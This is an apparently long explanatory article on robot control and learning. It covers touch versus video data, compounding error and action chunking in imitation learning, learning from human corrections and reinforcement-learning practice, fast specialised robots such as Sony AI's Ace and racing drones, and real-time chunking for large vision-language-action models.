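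The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *CoRL 2026重磅开源！Sharpa世界联觉模型实现真实扰动鲁棒手内操作*, reports on a Sharpa system that rotates objects using a depth camera at the wrist, touch, and a memory of its recent actions. According to the article, earlier policies often decay into nearly open-loop finger routines when sensors are noisy and shapes are unfamiliar. Sharpa trained the memory on nine objects and reused it for 49 new ones, which cut the share of drops from 6% to 0.3% and nearly tripled how far the objects turned. When someone pushed a cross-shaped block towards the palm of the real hand, the fingers worked it back into place within three to six seconds. The drop and rotation results show the value of the trained memory but don't isolate the value of touch.

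### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks uses Johansson's work to argue that the companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla want to train robots largely on video of people at work, and teleoperation gives the operator little or no sense of touch. Brooks says that even in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the great successes of learning from raw data, engineers first put the signal into a form that suited the problem, for example by dividing sound into frequency bands. He adds that they could build on a long history of recording and transmitting speech, pictures and text for other people to understand, and that no such history exists for touch. He calls it "probably dumb" to think that a machine can learn dexterity when we can't measure, store and replay touch, and he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal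 dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

A lot of handling can be done by sight. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says a robot can fold towels and T-shirts without finger sensors because it can see its grasp and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Han and colleagues chose tasks in which touch matters, but policies without touch still did well on some of them. π0.5 scored 79% at twisting caps, and LingBot-VLA scored 95% at separating stacked cups.

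T-Rex is a more direct test of whether video is the wrong data. Pretraining on human video raised its score from 18% to 45%, while 100 hours of robot recordings with touch raised it only to 34%. If Brooks means that video teaches a robot little about using its hands, this result is strong evidence against him. It is weaker evidence for the companies' plan, because every version of T-Rex also learned from teleoperated demonstrations of the test tasks. Adding the touch recordings to the video raised the score another 20 points. Per hour, the robot data also helped far more than the video, since there was over 200 times as much video.

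Brooks's point about preparing the signal holds up better. Raw touch readings helped much less than the output of a network that Han and colleagues designed and trained for touch, and the raw readings sometimes did harm. But the network learned most of its processing from data. The engineers contributed a standard fingertip and a separate input stage for each kind of sensor, which is much less than a theory of how human touch works. The network also trained on thousands of hours of recorded touch, so the tradition of recording touch that Brooks says is missing has at least begun.

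Brooks also suggests that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out, rather than mapping each sensation directly to an action. T-Rex works roughly this way, planning from vision and revising the plan by touch, although its plans last only about half a second.

Even when a robot has good sensors, the operator's limited sense of touch remains a problem. Holson notes that a robot trained on demonstrations can only perform as well as the person who steered it. The gloves that Niu and colleagues used track the operator's fingers, so the operators apparently had to judge contact mostly by eye. Heng and colleagues displayed the touch readings as coloured marks in a virtual-reality headset, so the operator still relied on sight to interpret them. For tasks with tight tolerances, where teleoperation is difficult, Niu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to improve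 on the demonstrations.

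## Why do small errors grow when a robot copies demonstrations, and does practice cure it?

A robot that learned by imitation can miss a stationary mug even if its model runs instantly. The human demonstrators steer well, so nearly all the recorded images show the hand about where it should be. Suppose the hand stays within a centimetre of the same path to the mug in every recording. The trained policy's commands are slightly wrong, and after a second the hand is two centimetres to one side. No demonstration shows the mug from there, so the next command is partly a guess and may well take the hand further off the path. Robotics researchers call this compounding error.

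The training score doesn't measure compounding error, because each recorded image shows the result of the person's last command, whatever the policy predicted. Scoring a driving model on recorded drives has the same flaw. Unlike the stick in the second section, which falls by itself, an arm and a mug stay where they are, and the error grows because the policy responds to it badly.

### Errors and task length

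Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert encountered. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of extra mistakes can be as high as

T²ε

In a task of T steps, the chance that the policy makes its first mistake at any given step is at most ε. After that mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers and get every remaining step wrong, for up to T mistakes in total. Summed over the T steps where the first mistake could happen, the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε.

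For a task of 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 commands a second, an error rate of 0.001 per step gives at most 250 mistakes, half of the task. If one mistake ruined every later step, the policy would finish without a mistake 61% of the time and average about 107 wrong steps across all attempts. For a task a tenth as long, the average would be about 1.3.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on demonstrations. The policy then controls the system and drifts, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reached. DAgger adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy on everything and repeats. The final training set therefore includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

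The limit then becomes

uTε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over right after it. With u = 1, the 500-step task has 0.5 expected mistakes instead of 250. If the expert needs 20 steps to recover, the limit is 10. If a mistake can't be undone, as when the robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the limit is 250 again.

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because DAgger's ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which are more varied and harder to learn than the expert's. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros. In Mario, the expert was a planning program that could label any situation. A person can't easily state the right angle for every joint of a robot they aren't controlling,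 so robot researchers usually let the person take over the controls instead.

### Actions on a continuous scale

These limits count the steps at which the policy's action differs from the expert's. That works for a game with a few buttons, but a joint angle can take any value, so a learned policy is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the worst case is then much worse than T². In some tasks, the error during operation exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows 2% per step becomes about 20,000 times larger in 500 steps, turning a tenth of a millimetre into two metres.

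Small errors can grow even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out without any correction. A proof of this uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections work on its own system but would make the other unstable. A policy that copies the expert closely has to respond to errors somehow, but the demonstrations don't show which response is safe.

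In a simulation of such a system, a policy trained by ordinary imitation went far off course. Sending no commands gave larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and this approach ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. A policy that generates its actions by denoising did better than ordinary imitation, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time helped further.

The theorem covers the worst case for policies that respond smoothly to what they observe and have at most a fixed amount of randomness, so it doesn't show that a typical robot task behaves this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the system can be unstable, like a balanced stick, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

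Frequent feedback reduces errors only if the policy responds correctly to each measurement, and near-perfect demonstrations contain few errors for it to learn to correct.

### Why it can help to look less often

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a robot in a stable system can keep its error within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is, if it carries out long enough chunks of actions without using new observations. The chunks needn't be very long, and making them longer than necessary helps little.

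As a simplified example, suppose the joint loops shrink any offset by 10% per step, while the policy's response to each new observation doubles it. If the policy takes a new observation at every step, the offset grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. If it takes one only every tenth step, the offset doubles once, and the joint loops then shrink it to 35% of that doubled size over the ten steps. The offset is therefore about 30% smaller after each ten-step chunk.

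This works because of the fast joint loops described in the first section, which bring two arms with the same target angles to nearly the same place even if they start from slightly different positions. The argument doesn't cover unstable systems, such as a balanced stick or a glass that has begun to slip. For these, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to some of the expert's commands as the robot carries them out, while recording the commands the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers. In simulated running robots, this worked about as well as methods that go back to the expert in several rounds.

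Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations for chunking. Two of these, given in the third section, are that a chunk keeps the robot to one plan and that it reduces the number of decisions that can go wrong. To test both, they built a "delayed" policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. This policy doesn't commit to a plan, and it makes as many decisions as a policy that uses the newest image.

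The table gives success rates in simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task in LIBERO-90. Tool hanging and transport belong to another benchmark, Robomimic.

| Task | Newest image at every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

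On LIBERO-90, using older images raised success by 25 points. One reason is that people also react to what happened earlier. In these recordings, the image from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the person's action best. When opening a drawer, for example, the person paused after reaching the handle. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long the pause has lasted, so at each step it has some probability of moving and otherwise waits.

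The other reason is that the hand has usually drifted less in an older image than in the newest one, so the older image looks more like the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in smooth, predictable systems, a delay of k steps limits the growth of errors as much as chunks of k steps do. In the worst case, errors in a 20-step task grow by a factor of around a million without delay and around 121 with a ten-step delay, again leaving out constants.

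A fixed delay wasn't enough for tool hanging, but a delay chosen at random for each step worked nearly as well as action chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since predictions from images of different ages have different errors. They found the same pattern on a real arm in three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 runs per policy. Chunks still seem to matter at high control rates. At 50 to 60 commands a second, the delayed policies fell short unless the robot carried out at least five commands at a time.

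The two groups disagree about why chunks work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the robot has to carry out the commands without using new observations, but the results with delayed policies are good evidence against that, at least for tasks like these. In both accounts, the robot does better when it acts on older information.

Acting on stale observations, which made π0.5 miss moving plates (see the fourth section), can therefore help a policy when the scene is static. Most demonstrations and benchmarks have static scenes, so they favor long action chunks, and a robot that only looked more often might do worse on them. A faster model isn't enough if the policy hasn't learned to correct its own mistakes.

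### Learning from corrections

People usually teach a robot to recover by watching it and taking over when it is about to fail. This is awkward with a robot hand because its fingers normally jump to match the person's when the person takes control. If the person's hand is open, the robot drops what it is holding.

*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the jump with a system called HandITL. At the moment of takeover, the system records the positions of both hands, and from then on it copies only the changes in the person's fingertip positions, so the robot's hand stays still until the person's fingers move. For the arms, it adds the movement of the person's wrists to the policy's commands, so a small correction adjusts the arms' path without interrupting the task. In a test that involved holding a bread clip, this cut the jump in the hand's command by 99.8%. Once in control,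 operators took 43 seconds on average to pick up small parts, compared with 53 by ordinary teleoperation, and over ten trials they had one failed grasp instead of eight.

The researchers then tested whether the corrections make better training data. Their robot has two arms with 21-joint hands, and its base policy came from 20 hours of teleoperated demonstrations. They added either one hour of new demonstrations or one hour of recordings in which a person corrected the policy, and trained each policy for the same length of time. The tasks were taking an assembly apart with an electric drill, doing the same by hand, and sorting small parts. The policies trained on corrections scored 19% higher on average than those trained on ordinary teleoperation data. The score counts completed stages rather than whole tasks, and each policy had only ten runs per task. Small corrections added to the policy's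 own movement generally worked better than having the person take over completely.

Han, Chen and colleagues (*DexHiL*, 2026) ran a similar comparison with one arm and a robot hand. They started from 30 demonstrations per task and added ten recordings in each of three rounds, either corrections or more demonstrations. With corrections, the robot pulled a tissue from a pack in 19 of 20 trials and picked up a plush toy in 13 of 20. With more demonstrations, it succeeded in 15 and 7. Either difference could be chance with so few trials, but both favor corrections, as in Li and colleagues' result. Each correction also took only about 3 seconds, compared with 10 for a demonstration.

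How training uses the corrections also seems to matter. DexHiL keeps only the part of each run after the last takeover and weights the corrections so that they make up half of the training. Without the extra weight, the robot picked up the toy in 4 of 20 trials, no better than with ordinary demonstrations.

Corrections have limits too. Li and colleagues note that corrections include clumsy or panicked movements. Their robot still couldn't align a drill bit to the millimetre, which they attribute to blocked views and low image resolution. A person who steps in only to prevent failures also can't teach the robot to work faster than people can steer it.

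### Practice with rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations because the robot tries variations and learns from the results. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that this can be quick on a real robot. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations of one task. The robot then practises while a person watches and sometimes takes over. A separate network classifies each attempt as a success or failure from the images, and success is the only reward.

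From these attempts, a *critic* network learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Later rewards count for less. If each step's delay reduces the reward by 1%, a reward of 1 for success shrinks to 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100, so training favors finishing quickly. Imitation learning, by contrast, treats slow and fast demonstrations as equally good examples.

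Robots trained with HIL-SERL learned to assemble parts of a computer motherboard, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf, to fit a timing belt with two arms, and to flip an object in a pan. Each task took between 1 and 2.5 hours of practice, and success was almost perfect on nearly all of them. The success rate was on average about twice that of imitation from the same amount of human data, and the robot worked 1.8 times as fast. Each policy is a small network that learns a single task, so these results don't show whether practice works for a general model.

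In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied practice to a large VLA from Physical Intelligence, using a method called RECAP. The robot tries the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes intervenes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP then rates each action by comparing the predictions made before and after it.

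Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 40 more. The predicted total is now 90 steps, ten fewer than before, so the actions in between were better than average. RECAP labels good actions "Advantage: positive" and poor ones "Advantage: negative", and trains the VLA on all of them. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot runs, the VLA is given the positive label and produces the kind of action that went with it, so it can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

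The robot had two arms with simple grippers, three cameras and no touch sensors. Its tasks were folding laundry, making double espressos with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes. After practice, it successfully made more than twice as many espressos per hour as before, and folded more than twice as many items per hour from a varied pile of laundry. Failures fell by about half. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, where the researchers measured success with button-up shirts. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

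Practice on T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections. If each attempt used its full limit of 200 seconds, one round would take about 17 hours of robot time, or roughly four hours on each of the four robots. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Together, the two rounds raised items per hour by about 50%. Practice on boxes took 600 attempts without human corrections and 360 with them in each round. Box output fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

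In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can remove a particular recurring error, though more than a thousand attempts is a lot for one shirt in one starting position.

Practice reduced the earlier failures without adding sensors or making the large model run faster, so a good part of those failures came from what the policy had learned rather than from how quickly it could react. But the tasks let the robot work at its own pace, so they don't test reaction speed much.

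### Practice in 2026

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) says that reinforcement learning during a robot's work has recently become practical at scale, although training on demonstrations remains the default. Much of the newer research tries to reduce the human work involved. RECAP still needs people to label attempts, step in and reset the scene. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which builds on HIL-SERL's approach, starts each task with 20 demonstrations and relies on human corrections.

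*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) automates most of this work. A vision-language model chooses a feasible task that the robot has been doing badly, starting from whatever scene the last attempt left, and judges the result by comparing pictures from before and after. The large model π0.5 stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains a smaller correction to its actions. Success over eight real tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one run of 456 attempts over 6 hours, a person had to restore the scene 30 times.

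*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene. Practice raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1% and shortened completion times by 6% to 17%. π0.5 averaged 61.4% success. The gains were uneven. Success with a cup rose from 33% to 83%, but after practice the robot still failed about half the time at pushing a T-shaped block into position.

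*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes three rounds of practice on precise tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector, which needs sub-millimetre accuracy, and capping a pen in mid-air with two hands. Its training method pushes the model towards the better of two actions and away from the worse one. The paper argues that this is a more direct signal than RECAP's label, which the model may partly ignore among its other inputs.

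### New tasks and sudden events

Most of these experiments measure success on the task the robot practised. HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, and RECAP fine-tunes a specialist from the general model. Folding new clothes in a new home shows that a practised skill can carry over to new objects and rooms, but not that practising one task, such as working with boxes, makes a robot better at another, such as making espresso.

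*VLRLA* (2026) comes closer to testing new tasks. It gives the model a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards as input, without changing the network's weights. The robot improved with experience even on tasks that weren't in its training. This makes practice faster, but the robot still has to try a new task before it gets better at it.

Practice also differs from imitation in how delay affects learning. A real robot practises with its real latency, so an attempt that fails because a command came too late earns a low reward. The policy can learn to approach more slowly, grip earlier or aim ahead. It can also learn movements that need no correction on the way, as when HIL-SERL learned to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, which Luo and colleagues describe as open-loop. Simulated practice can go much further, and the specialised robots in the next section rely on it.

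Even with practice, no policy can respond to a nudge before a sensor registers it, the limit described in the second section. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) shortens the delay in responding by adding a faster path. The large model proposes an action from an older observation, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts that action using the newest observation just before the robot moves.

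HIL-SERL's policies could cope when someone moved the object during an attempt, because they took in new images throughout and commanded movements relative to the hand's current position. They are small networks, each trained through practice on one task, so their quick corrections provide little evidence about whether a model with billions of parameters could learn to do the same.

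## How do specialised robots succeed at fast tasks?

A fast table tennis shot travels at about 20 metres per second, which would take it the length of the table in 0.14 seconds. The ball may also spin more than 160 times a second, so it curves in the air and bounces at an unexpected angle. Ace, a robot arm from Sony AI, returns shots like these. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche et al., 2026) describes it as the first real-world autonomous system that can compete with elite players. Ace's control network has a few million weights, about a thousandth as many as a typical VLA.

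### How Ace follows the ball

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, uses nine ordinary cameras around the court to photograph the ball 200 times a second (*Ace Research Project*). A computer compares the views to calculate the ball's position to within millimetres. Three further units measure spin. In each one, mirrors turn to keep the ball in front of a telephoto lens and an event camera, whose pixels respond only when the brightness changes (Robohub, *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players*, 2026). The system can track the logo printed on the ball as it turns, up to 700 times a second (O'Brien, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026).

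A policy trained by reinforcement learning then moves the arm in a cycle that repeats 1,000 times a second. It works from estimates of the ball's position and spin, so it doesn't have to interpret images. The cameras supply a new position only once every five cycles.

Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives Ace's total latency as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. The cameras and the position calculation take up about half of the robot's latency. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 cm in 20.2 milliseconds and 4.6 metres in 230 milliseconds.

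The short delay matters most when the ball clips the net and changes direction, because the robot then needs a new measurement to correct its stroke, as with the nudged mug. Ace changes its swing in time to return some of these balls, although they are rare and hard to simulate.

Serves are different because Ace tosses the ball itself. Engineers use a simulator in advance to find serve motions with a lot of speed and spin, then keep those that work on the real robot. The newer version searches for motions that still work when the toss varies a little, so fewer of them fail on the real robot.

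### Results against people

In April 2025, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace played five elite players, who trained 20 hours a week on average and had at least ten years' experience, and two professionals from Japan's league. According to *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026), a report from Japan's science agency, JST, Ace won three of five matches and seven of 13 games against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals and won one of seven games. Accounts of Ace's record sometimes confuse matches with games, several of which make up a match.

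Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers Ace's matches between February and April 2026 against eight professionals with current or recent rankings. Ace won at least one match against seven of them. External umpires officiated the matches against four of the players. Two of these were women, Miu Hirano, who was once fifth in the world, and Miyuu Kihara, then 26th, and Ace won every match against them. The other two were men, and Ace won half of its matches against one and a third against the other. The matches against the remaining four players were internal tests that followed the official rules.

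All eight were playing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to learn its weaknesses. Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but with much less spin.

Faster reactions probably explain little of the robot's improvement between 2025 and 2026. Sony AI's engineers cut the time to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, and a fast ball travels 3 cm in the 1.5 milliseconds saved. They made larger changes too, doubling the policy's size to about 4.5 million weights, fitting stronger motors, taking over 4 kg off the robot, improving the simulator and training the policy on shots from stronger players. Sony AI doesn't report how much each change contributed.

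Professionals' shots also left Ace less time to react, and the engineers dealt with this mainly through prediction. They added a reward for moving early to where the robot would hit the ball. Hirano noticed the result, saying "it felt like it was already waiting there."

People also rely on prediction, which is how they win points against Ace even though their latency is more than ten times as long. The clothes-folding arm in the third section, which runs the VLA π0.5, has a latency of about 127 milliseconds, shorter than a table tennis player's. That latency alone therefore doesn't rule out fast play, although long action chunks delay a robot's response further.

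### Racing drones

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show video from its camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best pilot.

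Swift's camera takes only 30 pictures a second, a quarter as many as the pilots see, and the network that finds the gates takes 40 milliseconds per picture. Between pictures, motion sensors track the drone's acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter, which weights each source by its uncertainty, combines these readings with the detected gates and a map of the track.

The policy then receives 31 numbers describing the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. It outputs four numbers, the total thrust and three rotation speeds, which a standard flight controller converts into motor commands. The network has two layers of 128 neurons and about 21,000 weights.

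Kaufmann and colleagues report a latency of 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 for expert pilots. On average, Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the pilots, about a quarter of its lead in the fastest race. It also accelerated harder and took tighter turns. The researchers suggest that Swift plans further ahead than people, who plan up to one gate ahead.

Swift raced in a laboratory setting, and its developers used a motion-capture system to prepare it. The organisers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking. The winning drone, MonoRace (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), has a single camera that takes 90 pictures a second. Its policy has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, without the usual inner control loops.

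MonoRace reached 28 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 48 cm during the 17-millisecond image delay that its developers assumed in simulation. The software corrects for the delay by estimating where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then adding the movement its motion sensors have recorded since. In simulation, this cut the typical position error from 29 cm to 10 cm, compared with treating each picture as current. The motion sensors also help when images are unusable. One drone finished the course with half of its images corrupted by electrical interference. Another flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

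MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished the first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest pilot in any heat took 19.14. The organisers recorded no times for its three opponents, or for MonoRace itself in the final, so crashes probably decided those heats. Speed also made the drone less reliable. The most cautious network completed 38 of 43 flights, while the one that won the separate time trial completed 5 of 7.

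### Learning in a simulator

Learning to race by trial and error on real drones would destroy many of them. Swift's policy instead learned from 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. If each step lasted a hundredth of a second, a real drone would need almost 12 days of continuous flight to gather the same experience.

A policy trained this way can fail on the real machine if the simulator models the physics or sensors inaccurately. Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift and three other controllers in increasingly realistic simulators. In the simplest one, all four completed the track, and a controller that followed a precalculated path was fastest. When the simulator included realistic air forces or sensor errors, only Swift could finish a lap.

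Swift succeeded because its training included the errors in the drone's position estimates and in the simulator's predictions. To measure these errors, the researchers flew the drone for about 50 seconds and compared the estimates and predictions with its true position, recorded by a motion-capture system. They then added the errors to the simulator and continued training.

Bahnam and colleagues had no motion capture at the race, so they varied the simulated drone. During training, they randomly changed most of its physical properties, such as drag and motor strength, by 40% or more. A policy that can fly all these different drones is more likely to fly the real one. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. One of the three controllers that failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' test had also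 trained on randomised simulations, so the method doesn't always work. The simulator predicted MonoRace's lap times well but not its crashes, because it didn't reproduce errors in the drone's vision.

Sony AI's engineers simulate table tennis for the robot Ace by using physics to calculate how the ball flies and bounces off the table and racket, and adding learned corrections. As Ace improved, it could play stronger opponents, whose shots exposed errors in the simulator. Hard smashes, for example, showed that the simulator overestimated air drag. Some shots that land on the table in simulation still fly too far in reality.

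Both Ace and Swift use a privileged critic during training. The critic is a network that estimates future reward. It is needed only during training, so it can receive exact positions from the simulator, while the policy receives only noisy measurements like those it will have on the real robot. Peter Dürr, who leads the Ace project, was surprised that the policy learned to combine data from its sensors and anticipate the ball's path through this training.

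These methods depend on an accurate simulator of the task. A few equations can describe the motion of a rigid ball or drone, and engineers can measure and correct the remaining errors. Cloth that folds or a soft fingertip that begins to slip is much harder to simulate.

### Walking and running

Engineers commonly train walking policies in simulators too, varying the ground's friction and the robot's weight and pushing the robot at random. The policy reads the joint angles and the body's tilt, then sends target angles to faster control loops at the joints. The humanoid in the first section uses a 50-hertz policy above a 500-hertz interface.

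That policy runs much less often than Ace's, but a human-sized robot falls slowly compared with a flying ball. By the calculation in the second section, a humanoid can tolerate a latency of about 90 milliseconds when it starts to topple. A 50-hertz policy reads its sensors every 20 milliseconds, so it has time to respond if the network runs quickly.

In April 2026, a humanoid in Beijing ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record. Running is repetitive, however, and an opponent can make balance much harder. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes a humanoid that exchanged forehands and backhands with the former champion. A high ball from Zheng sent it scrambling from side to side, and it lost its balance and fell on its back, but it got up within seconds.

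### Why these robots are hard to generalise

These robots show that learned control can be fast. They are fast partly because engineers decide in advance which few quantities matter and build a way to measure them, so a small network is enough to control the robot. The choice of measurements also limits what the robot can do.

MonoRace finds its position from the corners of rectangular gates, so a race with round gates would require a new vision system. It also can't detect other drones. In a race with four autonomous drones, it took an early lead, then crashed into a slower drone it was trying to lap. Swift doesn't track its opponent, and four of its ten losses to human pilots came from collisions with the opponent's drone.

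Ace's newer policy accepts commands to aim left, right or down the middle, and to add topspin, add backspin or leave the spin open. These nine combinations are the closest any of these robots comes to taking instructions. For a request such as "clear the table", nobody can list the relevant measurements in advance, so a VLA has to infer from the images what matters. The large network that does this takes up most of the computing time. The hard part is combining speed with generality, which none of these robots is designed to do.

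Table tennis robots also benefit from equipment that a home or workshop wouldn't have. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told O'Brien that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques" and that a two-eyed person stands little chance against so many cameras. The humanoids that played table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). MonoRace is good evidence that fast learned control doesn't need such equipment, at least when the landmarks have a known shape and position.

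These tasks involve little delicate contact. A racket touches a ball for about a millisecond, much less than Ace's latency, so Ace has to make all its corrections before the hit. Pushing a plug into a socket or turning a key can take seconds, and the robot has to keep adjusting its force throughout. Fast control of a racket or a drone is therefore weak evidence that a robot could insert a plug or turn a key.

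## Can a large model be made to react faster?

Unlike the specialised robots in the previous section, a robot that takes open-ended instructions needs a large network somewhere in its control system. Better chips and code shorten each run of that network, but the robot still can't use a new image until at least one run has finished. Ma and colleagues got a run of π0 down to 27 milliseconds, but even at that speed, an arm that takes 50 commands a second carries out one or two commands before the result arrives. On most hardware it carries out many more. Most remedies therefore change what the robot does while the model runs, instead of trying to make the model faster.

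### Planning the next movement during the current one

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses between chunks, but the chunks may not fit together. Suppose a hand is moving around the left side of a bottle to reach a mug. The model's next run starts from a new image and new noise, and its chunk may go around the right side. If the robot switches chunks halfway, the hand jerks sideways. If it averages the two chunks, the hand runs into the bottle.

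Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. On their robot, a model run plus the network delay takes about 120 milliseconds, or six commands, so the robot carries out six more commands from the old chunk before the new one arrives. Real-time chunking fixes the first six commands of the new chunk at those values while the model denoises the rest, much as photo software fills a gap in a picture to match its surroundings.

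At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished chunk and measures how far it departs from the old one. It then calculates a change to the partly denoised chunk that would shrink the difference, and adds that change to the step. Differences in the first six commands count fully, and differences in later ones count less and less. Commands beyond the end of the old chunk are unconstrained. The method compares more than the first few commands because otherwise the new chunk could still switch to the other side of the bottle right after them.

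Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a two-armed robot. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable and making a bed, with ten trials per task for each method and delay. In some trials they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. With real-time chunking, the robot worked equally fast at every delay, while a robot that paused between chunks got slower as the delay grew. Two methods that average overlapping chunks shook the arms so hard under the added delay that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking was faster than pausing even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, because the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less. However, it lengthens each run of the model from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

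The results show that a slow model needn't make a robot slow or jerky, but they don't show that the robot reacts quickly, because nothing in these tasks moves unless the robot moves it. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines a robot as running in real time if it never runs out of commands, which guarantees neither quick reactions nor smooth movement. If someone nudges the mug, real-time chunking still takes the next six commands from the old plan and pulls the following ones towards it.

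Delay still lowers success rates substantially in tests with moving objects. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator with tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. The controller applies forces, so it can't hold still while it waits for the next chunk. Ordinary chunk switching solved 91.5% of the tasks with no delay, but only 49% with a delay of four steps. At that same delay, real-time chunking solved 61.4% and the paper's own method, FreeBar, solved 68.3%. Part of the drop occurred because the robot also carried out more commands per chunk as the delay grew.

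FreeBar aligns the chunks with less computing than real-time chunking, because it pulls the new commands directly towards the old ones instead of running calculations backwards through the network to find the right change. Each run of π0 on a desktop graphics card took 86 milliseconds with FreeBar and 133 with real-time chunking. Yu and colleagues had a humanoid pick moving buttons off a conveyor belt, with 30 attempts per setting. When the robot carried out six commands per chunk, it succeeded in 57% of attempts with ordinary switching, 73% with real-time chunking and 90% with FreeBar. With twelve commands per chunk, both alignment methods succeeded in 77% of attempts.

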